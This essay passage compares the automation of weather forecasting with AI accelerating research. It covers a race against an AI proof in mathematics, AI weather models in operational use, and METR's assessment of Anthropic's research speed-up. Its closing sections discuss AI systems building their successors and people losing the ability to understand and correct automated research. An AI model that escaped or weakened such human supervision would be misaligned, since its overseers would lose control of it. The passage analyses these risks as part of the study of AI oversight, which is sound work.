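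If a machine solves the old problems, researchers can turn to new ones, but this protects them only if they can make progress on a new problem before the machine does. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes how little time they may have. Dor Minzer, a mathematician at MIT, had worked for seven years on problems related to the Unique Games Conjecture. With two doctoral students, he had proved a related but weaker conjecture, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, and was still writing the paper.

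On 11 September 2026 Minzer heard that OpenAI might soon announce a proof of the full conjecture. Three days later the team posted a 95-page manuscript, noting that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not what they wanted. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) calls the team's result a milestone in its own right. OpenAI's stronger result followed on 6 October.

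Minzer's team kept its claim to have been first with the weaker result, but few people can start again in another field after seven years of work. The Huxiu article warns that the constant risk of being overtaken will narrow the range of problems young researchers dare to choose. They need finished results to get jobs, so long projects become risky for them. A moving target is hard for people as well as machines, because people take years to learn a new area.

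Deciding which questions are worth answering is safer from automation because it depends partly on what people want, which accuracy scores can't determine. Weather services still decide what to forecast and for whom, even though forecast guidance has improved. But these decisions never needed many people, and most forecasters spent their time on the forecasts. If research follows the same pattern, humans will continue choosing problems for longer than they continue solving them, but choosing problems will not occupy everyone who now solves them.

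The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that moving to new questions delays AI's overtaking of researchers but does not prevent it. New questions give people a head start, and the best measure of its value is how long newly posed problems remain unsolved. Famous conjectures are unsuitable for this measurement because they were posed decades before any machine could attempt them. Mathematicians could record when they pose each new problem, how many people work on it, and when a person or an AI system solves it. If moving to new questions gives researchers lasting protection, the share of new problems they solve first should hold steady. If it only delays the loss, that share will fall with each generation of models, even though new questions never run out.

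## Whether gradual improvement gave forecasters time that researchers lack

The value of a head start on new questions depends on how fast AI systems catch up. Weather models improved slowly for most of the time forecasters used them. In 2015 Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated that forecasts three to ten days ahead were gaining about one day of skill per decade. At that pace, a forecaster working from 1980 to 2010 would have seen the six-day forecast become about as accurate as the three-day forecast had been at the start.

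### What forecasters did with the time

Because the models changed slowly, evidence about them stayed valid long enough to act on. Australia's weather bureau took six or seven years to extend automated drafts from one office to the whole country. At Bauer and colleagues' rate, the models gained roughly two thirds of a day of lead time in that period. The scores the bureau collected in 2015 were therefore still a fair guide to how well the drafts would do three years later. Forecasters in one office could also try the new role before the bureau asked everyone to adopt it.

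Forecasters could learn each model's faults for the same reason. Someone who noticed one winter that a model's temperatures were too high under cloud could correct for it until an upgrade changed the model's errors, perhaps several winters later. After an upgrade, forecasters could correct for new errors as soon as they spotted them, whereas the NWS did not refit its MOS equations until years later.

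Weather services did not always use the time well. The US government's requirements for hiring meteorologists, for example, stayed the same while the models gained about three days of lead time. It is hard to say how much the slow pace helped forecasters adapt, because for decades there was no period of fast improvement to compare it with.

### The arrival of AI weather models

That changed in 2022 and 2023, when NVIDIA, Huawei and Google introduced the AI weather models FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. According to Eos, they were about as accurate as the main European physics model on several important variables. The bigger difference was in speed and energy use. NVIDIA estimated that FourCastNet could produce a forecast up to 45,000 times faster than the European model, using 12,000 times less energy, though Eos calls such comparisons imperfect. The estimate covers only running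 the finished model, not training it on decades of reconstructed past weather, which scientists had produced with the help of physics-based models.

AI forecasts take little computing power, so weather services can run large ensembles. Lowry reports that the European weather centre launched an AI ensemble in July 2025 and the United States followed that December. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the model of that name built by Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst. Most global AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather with points about 31 kilometres apart. AICON is trained on the German service's own reconstruction, with points 13 kilometres apart, and forecasts in three-hour steps.

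The developers first trained AICON on day-long forecasts made up of eight three-hour steps, because training over longer periods usually improves a model's scores. The model then blurred small features, such as showers whose position it could not predict, so they went back to training on one step at a time. When they scored AICON against observations, it was competitive with the service's physics model, particularly for conditions near the ground in the short to medium range.

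The service also tested AICON in daily use, running it routinely from September 2025 and having its forecasting department check the results before the model went into full use on 2 March 2026. Six months is short compared with the several years of past forecasts that MOS needs, but a weather service can compare a global model's forecasts with a great many observations every day. The lack of a summer in the trial is a more serious limitation, because German forecasters had apparently not yet worked with AICON in the season when thunderstorms are most common.

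The National Hurricane Center moved even faster, and began using the hurricane model from Google DeepMind's WeatherNext family during the model's first season. At some ranges, the model's track forecasts that year were ahead of the official ones by half a day to nearly a full day of lead time, equal to five to ten years of progress at the general rate reported by Bauer and colleagues.

### Hurricane Isaias

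Hurricane Isaias showed how hard it can be to decide how much to trust a model with such a short record. It struck Destin, in the Florida panhandle, as a Category 2 hurricane on 9 October 2026. Lowry writes that the physics-based models tended to predict a weaker storm than the AI models did, and a landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Giving the two groups of models equal weight would have led people in the panhandle to expect the storm about half a day or more after it actually arrived.

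The DeepMind model had a record of only one full season and part of another, and most of the storms in the second had been in the Pacific. The American AI ensemble was in its first hurricane season. The AI models tended to agree, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because most such models learn from ERA5 and may share its faults. The physics-based ensembles had a much longer record and also agreed with each other, but both were wrong in the same direction, with track errors more than twice the five-year average.

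HurriLab, a weather technology company, later scored the ensembles on how close their tracks came to the real one and how closely the tracks within each ensemble agreed. DeepMind's ensembles did best, the European and American AI ensembles came next, and the physics-based ones were far behind. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the adoption of AI models at the hurricane center until earlier that year, so he had some stake in the result. The scores don't show how much weight the center's forecasters gave each model, but the DeepMind model's lead over the official tracks for the season suggests they didn't follow it completely.

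Forecasters learned within days which models had been right about Hurricane Isaias. A model's accuracy on one storm is weak evidence of its accuracy on the next, but each season brings more storms to test it on. A researcher deciding whether to trust a new AI system's choice of experiment may wait much longer to learn whether the choice was good. By then a newer system may have replaced that system, as happened during Epoch AI's test of invention.

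### How fast AI research is moving

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of how fast one AI company's research is moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment. The team estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Its members were not unanimous, and the team said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

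The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper.

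The figure of 1.9 depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. AI brought a similar jump to hurricane track forecasts. The newer internal models make a lasting change in that rate more likely.

Even a lasting acceleration may not come from AI doing research. An earlier Epoch AI study found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But its 80 per cent estimate of AI's share is subjective, and it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's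 staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The public can't settle the matter because of the redactions.

### Anthropic's threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for this kind of acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' progress at the old rate in one year, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

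On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

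In August Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

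Such delays are hard to avoid, because a benchmark measures a model after the research behind it is over. Australia's bureau could wait for its scores because its models hardly changed in the meantime. If Anthropic waited for equally firm evidence, the models tested might be a generation old. It instead relied partly on forecasts of its own progress, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

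### Whether faster progress feeds on itself

Better weather forecasts did little to help people build better weather models faster. Data assimilation is a partial exception, because a better model also produces a better starting state for its forecasts. But an accurate forecast for Albany doesn't help anyone design the next model. An AI system that can write code and run experiments, by contrast, can help build its successor, and the successor may help even more.

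Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help it would take to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. In this account, AI improves because companies train it with more computing power and researchers find better ways to use that power. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power grows as before, better methods must contribute three units instead of one. The required increase is smaller if computing power used to contribute less than half of the total, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

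Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, a simple economic model gives:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To make discovery two to three times as fast without extra computing power, AI would therefore have to provide the equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, putting their own speed-up at about 12 times.

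That agreement is weak evidence, since the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. An estimate based on how much more code Anthropic's engineers were producing earlier in the year put researchers' gain at only about 2.8 times. In Cotra's model, with equal contributions from computing power and methods, a gain of that size would make discovery about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only about a third faster. Unless AI was helping researchers much more by October, or was helping them a great deal with work other than coding, it explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

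A doubling also doesn't guarantee further acceleration. Progress will keep accelerating only if, with each generation of AI, research speed grows by a larger factor than the work needed to build the next one. Suppose, for example, that one generation takes 12 months to develop and each new one makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation needs 1.25 times as much work as the last, the next two will take 10 months and about 8 months. If each needs twice as much work, they will take 16 months and about 21 months. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, but the details are redacted.

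### Speed or trust

Fast improvement could shorten the period in which people and AI systems do better research together than AI does alone. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling about every four months. Suppose people can usefully guide AI from when it can do tasks that take a person an hour until it can do tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours. That growth would take a little over seven doublings, or about 29 months. If the doublings came twice as fast, it would take less than 15 months. A doctorate usually takes longer than either, so the work that students train for could disappear before they finish.

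Researchers may have more time in work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI can fully take over improving itself, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

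The opposing view is that institutions will set the pace, because they must trust an AI system before they let it work without people. Similarly, 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic says it has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible.

Recent weather forecasting supports this view less than the earlier record does. Australia's bureau took six or seven years to make automated drafts standard, but Germany's weather service moved AICON from routine trials to full use in about six months, and the hurricane center used DeepMind's model in its first season. Where new guidance was good and could be scored quickly, the need for trust did not delay adoption for long.

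AI companies can't quickly score much of their research, which is a reason to be more cautious. But they have competitors, whereas a national weather service has no rival in issuing official warnings. Anthropic's policy includes stricter safety recommendations for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes the company as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A company that spends six months checking each new system could fall a generation behind one that doesn't.

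Institutions can also keep people in the process after those people have stopped improving the results. A laboratory can require a person to approve every experiment indefinitely, but the approval helps only if that person can recognize a bad experiment. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may lose sight of some of its processes as they become hard for any group of people to understand and control. A reviewer in that position could still stop the work but would have little chance of correcting it. Approval rules would prolong a useful partnership only if laboratories used the delay to learn each new system's faults, as forecasters did between upgrades.
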